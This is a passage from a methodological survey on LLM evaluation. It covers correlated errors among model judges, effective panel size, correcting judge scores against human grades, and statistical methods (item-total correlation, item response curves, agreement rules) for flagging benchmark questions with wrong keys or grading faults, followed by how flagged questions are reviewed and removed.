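Suppose that both models accept only the true claim in another 80 pairs, and accept no claim in common in the last 10. Someone without an answer key sees 6 pairs with a shared contradiction and 84 pairs in which the models agree on one claim. This person can't tell the 4 shared errors from the 80 correct agreements, so the shared error could be anything from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't narrow this range, so any narrower estimate requires an assumption about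 which claims are true or how the models' errors are related.

The check's usefulness depends on how the models fail. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' yes-or-no answers unadjusted, contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. But many models answered yes too readily, which makes them accept both claims. After the researchers adjusted the threshold for a yes, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78%. For classifiers trained on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent verdicts, the share was as low as 5% on one dataset. A low count of contradictions may therefore mean only that the models are consistent.

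Each pair must also contain exactly one true claim, or the check may count an error that never happened. For a benchmark question with only one correct answer, a researcher could ask whether 15 is correct and then whether it is incorrect. The result is most useful as a minimum estimate of shared errors. Two candidate judges that share many contradictions are a poor combination, but two that share few still need to be tested against known answers.

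Pairing models from different families lowers their error correlation but hardly changes their shared error, as the earlier comparison of families showed. Shared error has two parts: the amount expected from the models' error rates alone, and the amount due to correlation. With one type of classifier, among the families with more than one model in the study, the first part was about 5% of false claims whether the paired models came from the same family or different ones. Changing family reduced only the second part, from 4.9% to 3.8%. A more accurate second model reduces both parts, unless its errors are also more correlated with the first model's.

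### How many votes a panel is worth

Some researchers use a panel of model judges and take the majority verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items.

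The effective panel size depends on the number of judges $k$ and the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Averaging nine judges with these correlations reduces random variation as much as averaging 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and no number of similarly correlated judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

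The formula's vote count doesn't convert directly into accuracy. The same panel was worth slightly fewer votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, than on the sentence task. Yet it was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench and only 72.0% on the sentence task. The panel's unanimous verdicts are more informative. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent.

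The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and it beat the panel on three other datasets. This comparison makes panels look worse than they are, because finding the best judge requires human labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average. Kohli also tried keeping only the best judge from each family, which reduced the effective panel size to 1.93. The more sophisticated voting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

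Not all of these errors are clear mistakes, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the items. But even on those items the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity isn't the main explanation. The judges also shared a tendency to choose "contradiction" too often. It made up 51% of the wrong verdicts on items that all nine missed, although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the items. More votes can't correct this shared bias, but a clearer definition of "contradiction" in the instructions might.

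Kohli's judges, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, but newer ones don't look more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three recent judge models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the other judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

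On six of seven sets of graded ratings, Jev and all three other judges gave lower marks on average than the people who supplied the labels. The people may have followed unstated rating conventions that the models did not, which Rao and Callison-Burch note could produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, agreement between the judges is a poor guide to whether people would agree with them.

### Calibrating a judge for each model

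Neither consistency nor a larger panel can reveal these errors, so someone has to grade a sample of answers by hand. The sample should be random and include answers that the judge accepted, because the shared errors are hidden among them. Reviewing only the rejected answers would miss every wrong answer that the judge marked right.

The researchers should then calculate the judge's error rates separately for each model it grades. A case from Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much these can differ. Mistral Large judged two models' reasoning on MMLU-Pro biology questions without seeing the final answer letters:

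| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Right answers the judge accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |

The two middle rows come from a separate sample, so the rows don't combine exactly. Gemma was nearly five points better, but the judge put it almost 13 points behind, mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced a similar reversal, so a judge doesn't always favour its own family. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, and a model can reach the right option by poor reasoning.

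Lee and colleagues correct a judge's score with a standard formula:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{judged accuracy} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}}{\text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

For the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a score of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. Any error in the two rates carries over into the corrected score, and a small denominator magnifies it. When Fiedler applied the rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 13 points to 33. Using separate rates for each model removed that bias, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points.

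The corrected estimate can even be less precise than one that ignores the judge. If people grade 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the 50% example, the corrected accuracy is uncertain by about nine points either way, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. The average of human grades on 200 randomly chosen answers would be uncertain by only about seven points.

Fiedler got better results from the PPI++ method, which starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people accept 50% of 200 answers, while the judge accepts 62% of the same 200 and 60% of the full set. The sample was apparently a little easier than the full set, so the estimate should come down slightly. With this judge, the best weight for the two-point difference is about 0.6, which makes the estimate 50 − 0.6 × 2 = 48.8%, with an uncertainty of about 5.5 points. A judge that couldn't tell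 right answers from wrong ones would get a weight near zero. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of five.

A judge's error rates measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 versions of a coding agent, most of them running on different models. The judges were more likely to accept failed repairs from more capable agents. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the repairs that failed may have been sound, since tests can be too strict and Li had not yet had people review them. That would change the explanation for the result, but each version would still need a new sample of human-graded answers.

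A report that uses a model as a judge should give, for each model it evaluates, the number of answers people graded, the share of right answers the judge rejected and the share of wrong answers it accepted, with uncertainty intervals for both shares. If these error rates differ clearly between two models, the raw scores can't show which is better. The wrongly accepted answers are also worth keeping for diagnosis, because the response matrix recorded these failures as successes.

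## Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Answer keys contain mistakes, and one wrong key can change every model's mark on a question. Checking thousands of keys by hand is slow and requires experts in every subject, so researchers usually search the response matrix for questions with an odd pattern of answers and check only those. For example, one answer key in *Beyond Accuracy* listed three sampling methods in the wrong order, and at most one model had agreed with it.

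### Strong models against the key

The simplest sign of a faulty question is that several strong models agree on an answer other than the key. Their agreement matters, not just their failure. Suppose 12 models all miss two four-option questions. On one question, 11 choose C. On the other, they split evenly among the three options other than the key. The even split looks like guessing, which suggests a hard or badly worded question. When 11 models choose C, either C is right or it matches a common mistake.

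*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, uses a cruder rule. It tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions and sent experts the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly. The paper notes that such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly keyed, or may have a second defensible answer. Because the rule ignores which wrong answers the models chose, it probably flags more questions that are hard but not faulty.

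*From Small to Large* (2026) shows how well the agreement rule worked on medical questions. All twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys without seeing the models' answers. After a second review, 59 of the 94 questions (63%) were still classed as faulty, meaning that the key was wrong or outdated, the question was ambiguous, or another option was equally defensible. On 45 of the 94, the reviewer's answer matched the one most models gave. The auditor was also a language model, so it may make some of the same errors. The researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to check.

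### When stronger models do worse

Counting the strong models that disagree with the key ignores the weak models' answers. On a sound question, stronger models should be right more often than weaker ones. A wrong key tends to reverse this pattern, because weak models guess and sometimes match the key, while strong models work out the true answer and are marked wrong.

One way to detect the reversal is the item-total correlation, the correlation between the models' marks on one question and their total scores. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a benchmark. If only the two best models get a question right, the correlation is 0.87. If only the two worst do, it is −0.87, and someone should check the answer key.

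Land and Bikel, in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more detailed version of this idea. They describe each question by a curve that gives the probability of a right answer at every level of ability:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The letters have these meanings:

- $\theta$ is the model's ability, which is the same for all questions.
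- $b$ is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
- $a$ is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the curve changes around $b$.
- $c$ is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the key. With four options and random guessing it would be 0.25.
- $d$ is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key.

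A hard question has a high $b$, but its ceiling is still close to 1, because a strong enough model would solve it. If the key is wrong, the ceiling should be close to 0, since greater ability makes a model less likely to give the keyed answer.

Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities, using only questions on which better models clearly tend to do better, so that wrong answer keys have little influence. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit a curve to each question. The fitted ceiling $d$ was unsatisfactory on its own. More than 12,000 of the 19,164 fitted questions had a ceiling above 0.999, which leaves little to rank them by. The fitting procedure could also settle on a poor curve. It gave one wrongly keyed question a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models did worse on it.

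So they fit each question twice more, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and choose the best $a$, $b$ and $c$ each time. A curve with $d = 1$ can rise or stay flat, but it can't fall. A curve with $d = 0$ can fall or stay flat, but it can't rise. The flag is the difference in how well they fit:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to each model's actual mark, averaged over the models. Values closer to zero mean a better fit, so a positive $\Delta\ell$ points to a wrong key.

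An invented example has ten weak, ten middling and ten strong models, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1:

| | Weak models right | Middling | Strong | $\ell(d=1)$ | $\ell(d=0)$ | $\Delta\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, correct key | 2 | 3 | 6 | −0.595 | −0.657 | −0.062 |
| Too hard for all, so they guess | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.611 | −0.611 | 0 |
| Wrong key | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.393 | −0.312 | +0.081 |

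For the question with the wrong key, the curve with $d = 0$ falls from 30% to 10% to zero, matching the marks exactly, while the best fit with $d = 1$ is a flat line at 13%. For the hard question, the curve with $d = 1$ rises and matches the marks, while the best fit with $d = 0$ is a flat line at 37%. When every model guesses, both curves are flat and fit equally well, so difficulty alone doesn't get a question flagged.

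The method can't distinguish a question with a wrong answer key from one with a distractor that misleads only strong models. If weak models guess and strong ones reason their way to the same distractor, the marks will again be 3, 1 and 0, and $\Delta\ell$ will again be +0.081. Land and Bikel acknowledge this, and think it explains why the method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA, whose distractors are meant to look plausible. They counted all six as false alarms because experts wrote and validated GPQA's keys and the questions are hard for non-experts to judge, but some of the six may still be real errors.

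### How precise the curve method is

Land and Bikel tested the method with 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 questions. To calculate its precision, the share of flagged questions that are faulty, they needed to know which answer keys were wrong. Reviewing that many questions by hand was impractical, so they took their reference labels from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for the key and for the main alternative, then labelled the key correct, wrong or a matter of taste.

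| Ranking method | Precision in the top 100 | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the fits with $d=0$ and $d=1$ | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten ablest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

In the top 200, comparing curves finds only seven more faulty questions than a simple count among the ten strongest models. Most of the benefit comes from looking at strong models instead of all models. The count also needs less data, so it suits someone who has results from only a few models. When Land and Bikel cut the pool to seven models, the count had a precision of 75% in the top 100, against 71% for the curves. With 29 models, the curves led by 90% to 86%.

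The figures in the table leave out the questions that GPT-5.4 labeled a matter of taste. If these count as faulty, which seems fair for a benchmark that accepts only one answer, the precision over all 874 flags is 81%.

Using a model for the reference labels probably makes the method look better than it is. The method flags questions where strong models disagree with the key, and GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, is likely to disagree for the same reasons, good or bad. It was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the pool hardly changed the ranking, but any systematic errors it shares with the other models would remain. Land and Bikel also read the highest-ranked questions themselves, except those from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many errors but sometimes judged the key correct when neither answer was clearly better.

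The 95% figure is also weak evidence about ordinary reasoning questions, because 842 of the 874 flags come from benchmarks in which a model has to pick the best of several responses. These benchmarks supply about 70% of the questions, and they often assign labels by mechanical rules. In one part of RM-Bench, the response labelled as better is a good answer shortened to a sentence or so, and the other is a detailed answer with an error inserted. The short version can be nearly useless, and the method flagged about a third of these pairs.

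It flagged only 26 of 6,211 questions from multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. Land and Bikel read the 19 with the highest scores. In all 16 MATH questions, two options gave the same answer in different notation. Two of the three GSM8K questions had wrong answer keys. In one of them, a basketball player scores 14 points in one game and 4 in the next, but the key gives the total as 14. In the third question, a carriage costs \$15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each later hour. Three paid hours come to \$75 or \$105, depending on whether the price doubles once or every hour.

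Questions that every model misses need separate treatment because their marks don't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel removed 27 such questions before fitting any curves and read them by hand. They judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste. These questions too came from benchmarks that compare responses, so the result may not apply to other kinds of benchmark. On a benchmark of very hard questions, many more of the questions that every model misses would presumably have correct labels.

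### If one ability explains the score

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the way people report results. A benchmark usually gives each model a single score, the share of questions it got right. If that score captures everything the marks reveal about a model, then all the questions must measure one underlying ability. Truong and colleagues show that, if a model's marks are otherwise independent of each other, the chance of a right answer must then follow the Rasch model:

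$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta - z)$$

This is the earlier formula with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and the same discrimination for every question, where $z$ is the difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so across many models, the ones that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. A question that breaks this pattern is worth checking for faults.

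They measure the pattern with three statistics, all of which should be positive for a sound question:

- **Average tetrachoric correlation.** This treats each right-or-wrong mark as the result of a hidden continuous score that did or didn't pass a threshold. It estimates how far the hidden scores for two questions rise and fall together, then averages over all the other questions.
- **Item scalability.** This adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with the amount of random variation to expect.
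- **Item-total correlation**, as described above.

The assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability can be wrong even when no question is faulty. For example, a benchmark might consist mostly of mathematics but include a few law questions. If the models that are best at mathematics are worse at law, the law questions will correlate negatively with the rest, and all of them may be flagged. Truong and colleagues show that the correlations should stay positive if different skills tend to go together and every question rewards more skill. The first condition is plausible for general-purpose models but less so for a pool with many specialised ones. Calculating the statistics separately for each subject would be a simple precaution.

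These statistics can also reveal grading faults. A GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at \$0.25 each and four ice cream bars at \$0.50 each. The grader accepted \$7 but rejected \$7.00, so it penalised models for using the question's own notation. Checking the answer key alone would not have uncovered this, because the key is correct.

Truong and colleagues applied their method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Reviewers examined the 50 questions in each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. They included doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method was most precise, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty.

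Truong and colleagues count ambiguous wording and grading errors as faults, as well as wrong keys, and some of these are very common. In a separate test, they examined 100 GSM8K questions and considered about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grader. If those 100 were typical, picking GSM8K questions at random would already have a precision of about 30%.

The variety of the models matters as well as their number. On GSM8K, precision rose as Truong and colleagues included larger models, newer models and models from more organisations. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most benchmark makers test.

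### Audits that confirmed fewer flags

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, obtained a much lower precision on cybersecurity questions. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks and flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the key. This produced 1,140 flags among 48,662 questions. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them against authoritative sources, such as official vulnerability databases and internet standards:

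| Finding | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong and the models are right | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both are wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One confirmed error is in a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key gives 60 bytes, and the models correctly answered 52. But for nearly two thirds of the flagged questions, the models had agreed on a wrong answer. At most 35% of the flagged questions had a wrong key, counting every uncertain case.

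These results are more convincing than a model's unaided opinion, because the checker had to find evidence. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Some answer keys are still hard to call right or wrong. For example, one question asks for a severity rating of a software flaw, and two official assessments of that flaw disagree about whether it exposes data or only causes a crash.

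Two benchmarks, AthenaBench and SecEval, account for 1,011 of the 1,140 flags. SecEval has many questions with several correct options, and its instructions led some models to choose only one. If half of the models choose the same single option, the rule flags the question even though its key may be correct. Some of the SecEval flags may therefore come from the instructions rather than from a faulty key or a misconception.

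In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked for suspicious questions without running extra tests. They used three models' saved answers to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers were the same and differed from the answer key. Only two models had given a readable answer on 17 of those questions.

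No one has reviewed the 134 questions, which Degtiarev and colleagues call candidates, so the share that is actually faulty is unknown. The three models share so many errors that they will often agree on a wrong answer even when the answer key is correct. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. The 8.9% is similar to an independent estimate of MMStar's error rate, but the two figures could reflect different questions.

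Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, flagged 140 questions in five benchmarks, either because seven models disagreed with the key or after a manual review. They checked three of the GPQA questions by hand and found independent evidence that one had a wrong key. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same distractor twice. These checks provide very little evidence about the agreement rule, because all seven models chose the same option other than the key only on the question with the wrong key.

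The distribution of the 140 flags is more informative:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy of the seven models | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 95.1% | 0.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 2.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 4.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 9.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 13.2% |

Flags become more common as accuracy falls. Harder benchmarks may have more errors in their answer keys, since their questions are harder to write and check. But models also make more mistakes on these benchmarks, so they have more chances to make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues rightly warn against treating the number of flags as an error rate.

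### Why precision varies so much

The audits used different rules, different models and different definitions of a fault:

| Audit | Rule | Flags checked | Confirmed | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel | Curve with $d=0$ fits better | Top 200 | 95% | Model |
| Truong and colleagues | Low correlation with other questions | Top 50 per benchmark | Up to 84% | People |
| *From Small to Large* | All 12 models wrong, at least 8 on the same answer | 94 | 63% | Model |
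| Berriche and colleagues | Half of the models on the same answer | 998 | 24% | Model with sources |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven models against the key, or manual review | 3 | 1 of 3 | People |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | All readable answers agree | None | Unknown | No one |

The same rule can have very different precision on different benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a rule flags 40 of those 50. It also flags some of the 950 sound questions, because the models share misconceptions about them. If it flags 4% of the sound questions, that adds 38 false alarms, and precision is 40/78, or 51%. If it flags 12% on an otherwise identical benchmark, there are 114 false alarms and precision drops to 26%.

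| Wrong keys in 1,000 questions | Wrong keys flagged | Share of sound questions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 4% | 38 | 51% |
| 50 | 40 | 12% | 114 | 26% |
| 10 | 8 | 4% | 40 | 17% |

The rule catches 80% of the wrong keys in all three cases. Its precision falls if the models share more misconceptions or the benchmark has fewer errors. A careful benchmark maker should therefore expect most flags to be false alarms, and low precision does not prove that the rule is bad.

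Precision also depends on how far down the list the reviewers go. Suppose that 20 of the 21 most suspicious questions in the first case have wrong keys. Precision would be 95% for those 21, but it is 51% for the full list of 78. This partly explains why Land and Bikel's figure for their top 200 is so much higher than Berriche and colleagues' figure for nearly all of their flags. It can't be the full explanation, because Land and Bikel's full list still reached 81% with matters of taste included.

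The measured precision also depends on the reviewers' standards. In the physics audit from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reviewers of the same case often disagreed about whether the question or its answer key was sound, so a stricter team could report a noticeably different precision for the same flags.

Even a precision of 26% can save a lot of work. In the second case, reviewers would find 40 wrong keys by reading 154 flagged questions, but they would have to read about 800 questions picked at random to find as many. Flags help reviewers decide what to read first, but a person who knows the subject still has to judge each question before anyone changes its key.

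### What the flags miss

All of these methods depend on models disagreeing with the key, so they can't find a wrong key that the models have learned. Benchmark questions and answers often circulate online, and a model that saw them in training may reproduce a wrong answer and be marked correct. In the example with 30 models, the wrong key had 3, 1 and 0 models agreeing with it. If five of the ten strong models had memorised it, the numbers would be 3, 1 and 5, $\Delta\ell$ would drop from +0.081 to −0.046, and the question would look difficult but valid.

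Land and Bikel may have found a model that learned such errors. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, trained to score other models' responses. On benchmarks that compare responses, it agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, whereas similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included some of the benchmark questions, or it may have been tuned too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data aren't public. The method could still flag the wrong labels because only one model stood out, but it would have missed them if most strong models had learned the same labels.

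A wrong answer key can also match a mistake that models make on their own, which seems most likely when a language model helped write the key. Models that share the mistake are then marked right, as with a mistaken judge model. Other faults leave no pattern because the models don't agree on an answer. For example, if the correct answer is missing from the options, the models may scatter across the wrong ones. An ambiguous question also won't stand out if every model reads it as intended.

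Missed faults are harder to measure than precision, because someone has to check the unflagged questions. *From Small to Large* provides a partial measure. Its auditor reviewed 612 questions, including 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve models had solved, and found 125 to be faulty. Only 59 of these were among the 94 questions on which at least eight models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The agreement rule alone would therefore have missed more than half of the faults the auditor found.

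*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested a different kind of flag, based on the probabilities that models give to the answer options. It compared the flags with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts considered flawed. Depending on the signal, the flags caught between two and four of the nine. Nine flawed questions are too few to estimate the detection rates precisely, but a benchmark maker couldn't rely on these signals to find every fault.

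Using several methods helps because each can find faulty questions that the others miss, as Truong and colleagues' three statistics did on GSM8K. Flagging a question when any of the three looked suspicious found more faults in the end, but flagging it only when all three did gave higher precision among the first questions reviewed. Requiring all three therefore suits a team with time to review only a few dozen questions. Their reviewer also found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that an earlier systematic cleaning had missed.

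Software errors can hide faults too. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program replaced some of the models' answers with the key's answer. This cut unanimous flags on MMStar from 134 to 12, and a researcher who saw only the lower number might have concluded that the benchmark was nearly clean. The flags should always come from the models' actual answers.

A random sample of the unflagged questions is also worth reviewing. In the invented benchmark with 78 flags, 10 wrong keys remain among the other 922 questions, or about 1.1%. A sample of 100 would contain about one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. Finding no faults in such a sample makes a fault rate above about 3% unlikely among the unflagged questions, but it doesn't show that they are free of errors.

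## Reviewing flagged questions and correcting the benchmark

In September 2026, Chen corrected their own June report that 67 models from 21 providers had all missed the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a selection of problems from the MATH benchmark. The shared misses had looked like strong evidence of a weakness common to every model. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) traces 16 of the 17 to grading defects and one to a truncated answer, which leaves none that every model got wrong. In two cases, the grader could not match any response to the answer keys, "x=5" and "864 inches²".

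### What the all-wrong rate can show

Chen studied the all-wrong rate because it limits how much combining models can improve accuracy. A majority vote, or a program that picks one model for each question, always returns an answer that some model gave, so the result is wrong whenever all the models are wrong. With an all-wrong rate of $\beta$, accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$, which was 94.8% with the June figures.

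The correlations between pairs of models can't determine this rate. Chen proves it with an example of three models, which the following table turns into two groups answering four questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group:** model A | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Model B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Model C | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Second group:** model D | wrong | right | right | wrong |
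| Model E | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Model F | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Every model misses two questions, and any two models in the same group share exactly one miss, the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for every pair. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in the first group and 25% in the second, where all three models miss Q4. Because kappa between pairs doesn't determine the all-wrong rate, the only way to find it is to count the questions that every model missed.

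To judge whether 17 was a surprising number of questions for every model to get wrong, Chen calculated the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. The calculation assumed that one hidden factor, much like difficulty, makes all models more or less likely to fail on a question. It predicted that every model would fail on 2.1% of the questions, but the observed rate was 5.2%. The predicted and observed rates matched for two models, but the gap grew as Chen added more, and with all 67 the observed rate was 2.5 times the predicted rate.

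A common cause of failure produces this pattern. Suppose that 5% of questions defeat every model for the same reason, and that each model otherwise fails independently 10% of the time. With $m$ models, the all-wrong rate is

$$\beta = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10^m$$

The share of questions that every model fails is 6% for two models and stays at 5% however many more are added. Without the common cause, it would be 1% for two models and practically zero for five. The excess could come from a blind spot the models share, as Chen inferred, or equally from an answer key that no answer can match, which makes every model fail whatever its ability.

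The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% in June, which was a warning sign because *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* lists a 2024 score of 94.8% on MATH. After the audit, the best score was 98.8%, or about 4 misses instead of 54. Correcting only the 17 questions would have raised the June score to 88.8% at most, so the marking problems must also have affected many questions that some models got right.

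The audit changed the counts on other benchmarks as well:

| Benchmark | Missed by every model, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

In June, Chen had tried to screen out faulty programming problems by keeping only those where the grader accepted a known correct program, but some problems have several correct outputs and the grader accepted only one. The GPQA figure corrects the earlier all-wrong rate of 12.7%. Most of those ten questions made no sense without their options, and at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that did make sense. This result depends slightly on the grading rule, since four of the 54 would count as all-wrong if all five judge models had to approve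 an answer. Raters working blind considered the wording of the remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

Finding none in 330 still allows for a true rate of up to about 1.1%. Some of Chen's other June figures may need correcting too. The comparison of error correlations within and between model families used a mix of benchmarks that includes MATH-500, so grading defects may have inflated both correlations.

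### Who checks a question, and what they see

Anyone could have spotted the trouble with "x=5", but most flagged questions need reviewers who know the subject. A workable order for the review is:

1. Two people solve the question separately, seeing only what the models saw. They write down their answers and any assumptions they had to make.
2. They look at the answer key, and then at the written solution if there is one.
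3. They look at the models' most common answers, without the models' names, and consider whether any of those is also defensible.
4. They decide whether the fault lies in the question, the key or the grader, or whether there is none.
5. A third person settles disagreements. If that isn't possible, the question counts as uncertain.

Solving a flagged question before looking at the key matters because a wrong key can look convincing. In one question from SVAMP, a set of school word problems, "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies." There are 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The correct answer is 14, but the key lists 2. A reviewer who sees the 2 first will quickly think of 28 ÷ 14 and may not notice that this gives the number of cookies per bag.

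OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a partly blind review of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a judgement before reading the analysis behind the flag, but they had the reference solution from the start. Someone who knows the intended solution may think a vague task description is clearer than it is, so the engineers may have missed some badly specified tasks.

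The reviewers also saw only flagged questions. Reviewers who know that every question was flagged may keep looking until they find a fault. Mixing in some unflagged questions, without revealing which they are, would reduce this effect.

### Removing bad questions: the platinum benchmarks

Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, they can repair the question or remove it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, mostly by removing faulty questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Several models answered each question, and the researchers inspected every question that at least one model had missed.

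If a question was sound but its answer key was wrong, the researchers corrected the key. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One GSM8K problem contradicts itself by giving the number of cattle stalls first as ten and later as twenty. An MMLU question asks about a curve but omits its equations, so repairing it would have meant inventing a new question. Of 300 SVAMP questions, the researchers removed 27 and corrected the keys of 3.

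Faulty questions accounted for about three quarters of the models' failures on SVAMP, about half on GSM8K, and about a tenth on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether models can tell what a pronoun refers to. So when models score 95% on a benchmark, it isn't safe to assume that the remaining 5% is all label noise or all the models' fault.

Some of the remaining failures were on surprisingly simple questions. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, were wrong about whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event over 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made the same mistake in about 20% of similar problems whose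 answer was a prime number. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the examples are now useful mainly for showing that faulty questions can obscure real weaknesses.

Reviewers also make mistakes. MMLU-Redux, the part of MMLU that experts re-annotated, separates unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct option, questions with several correct options, and wrong answer keys. It shares 100 high-school mathematics questions with the platinum project, and the two teams agreed on 99 of them. On the remaining question, an expert had changed a correct answer key to a wrong one.

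### Repairing them: HLE-Verified

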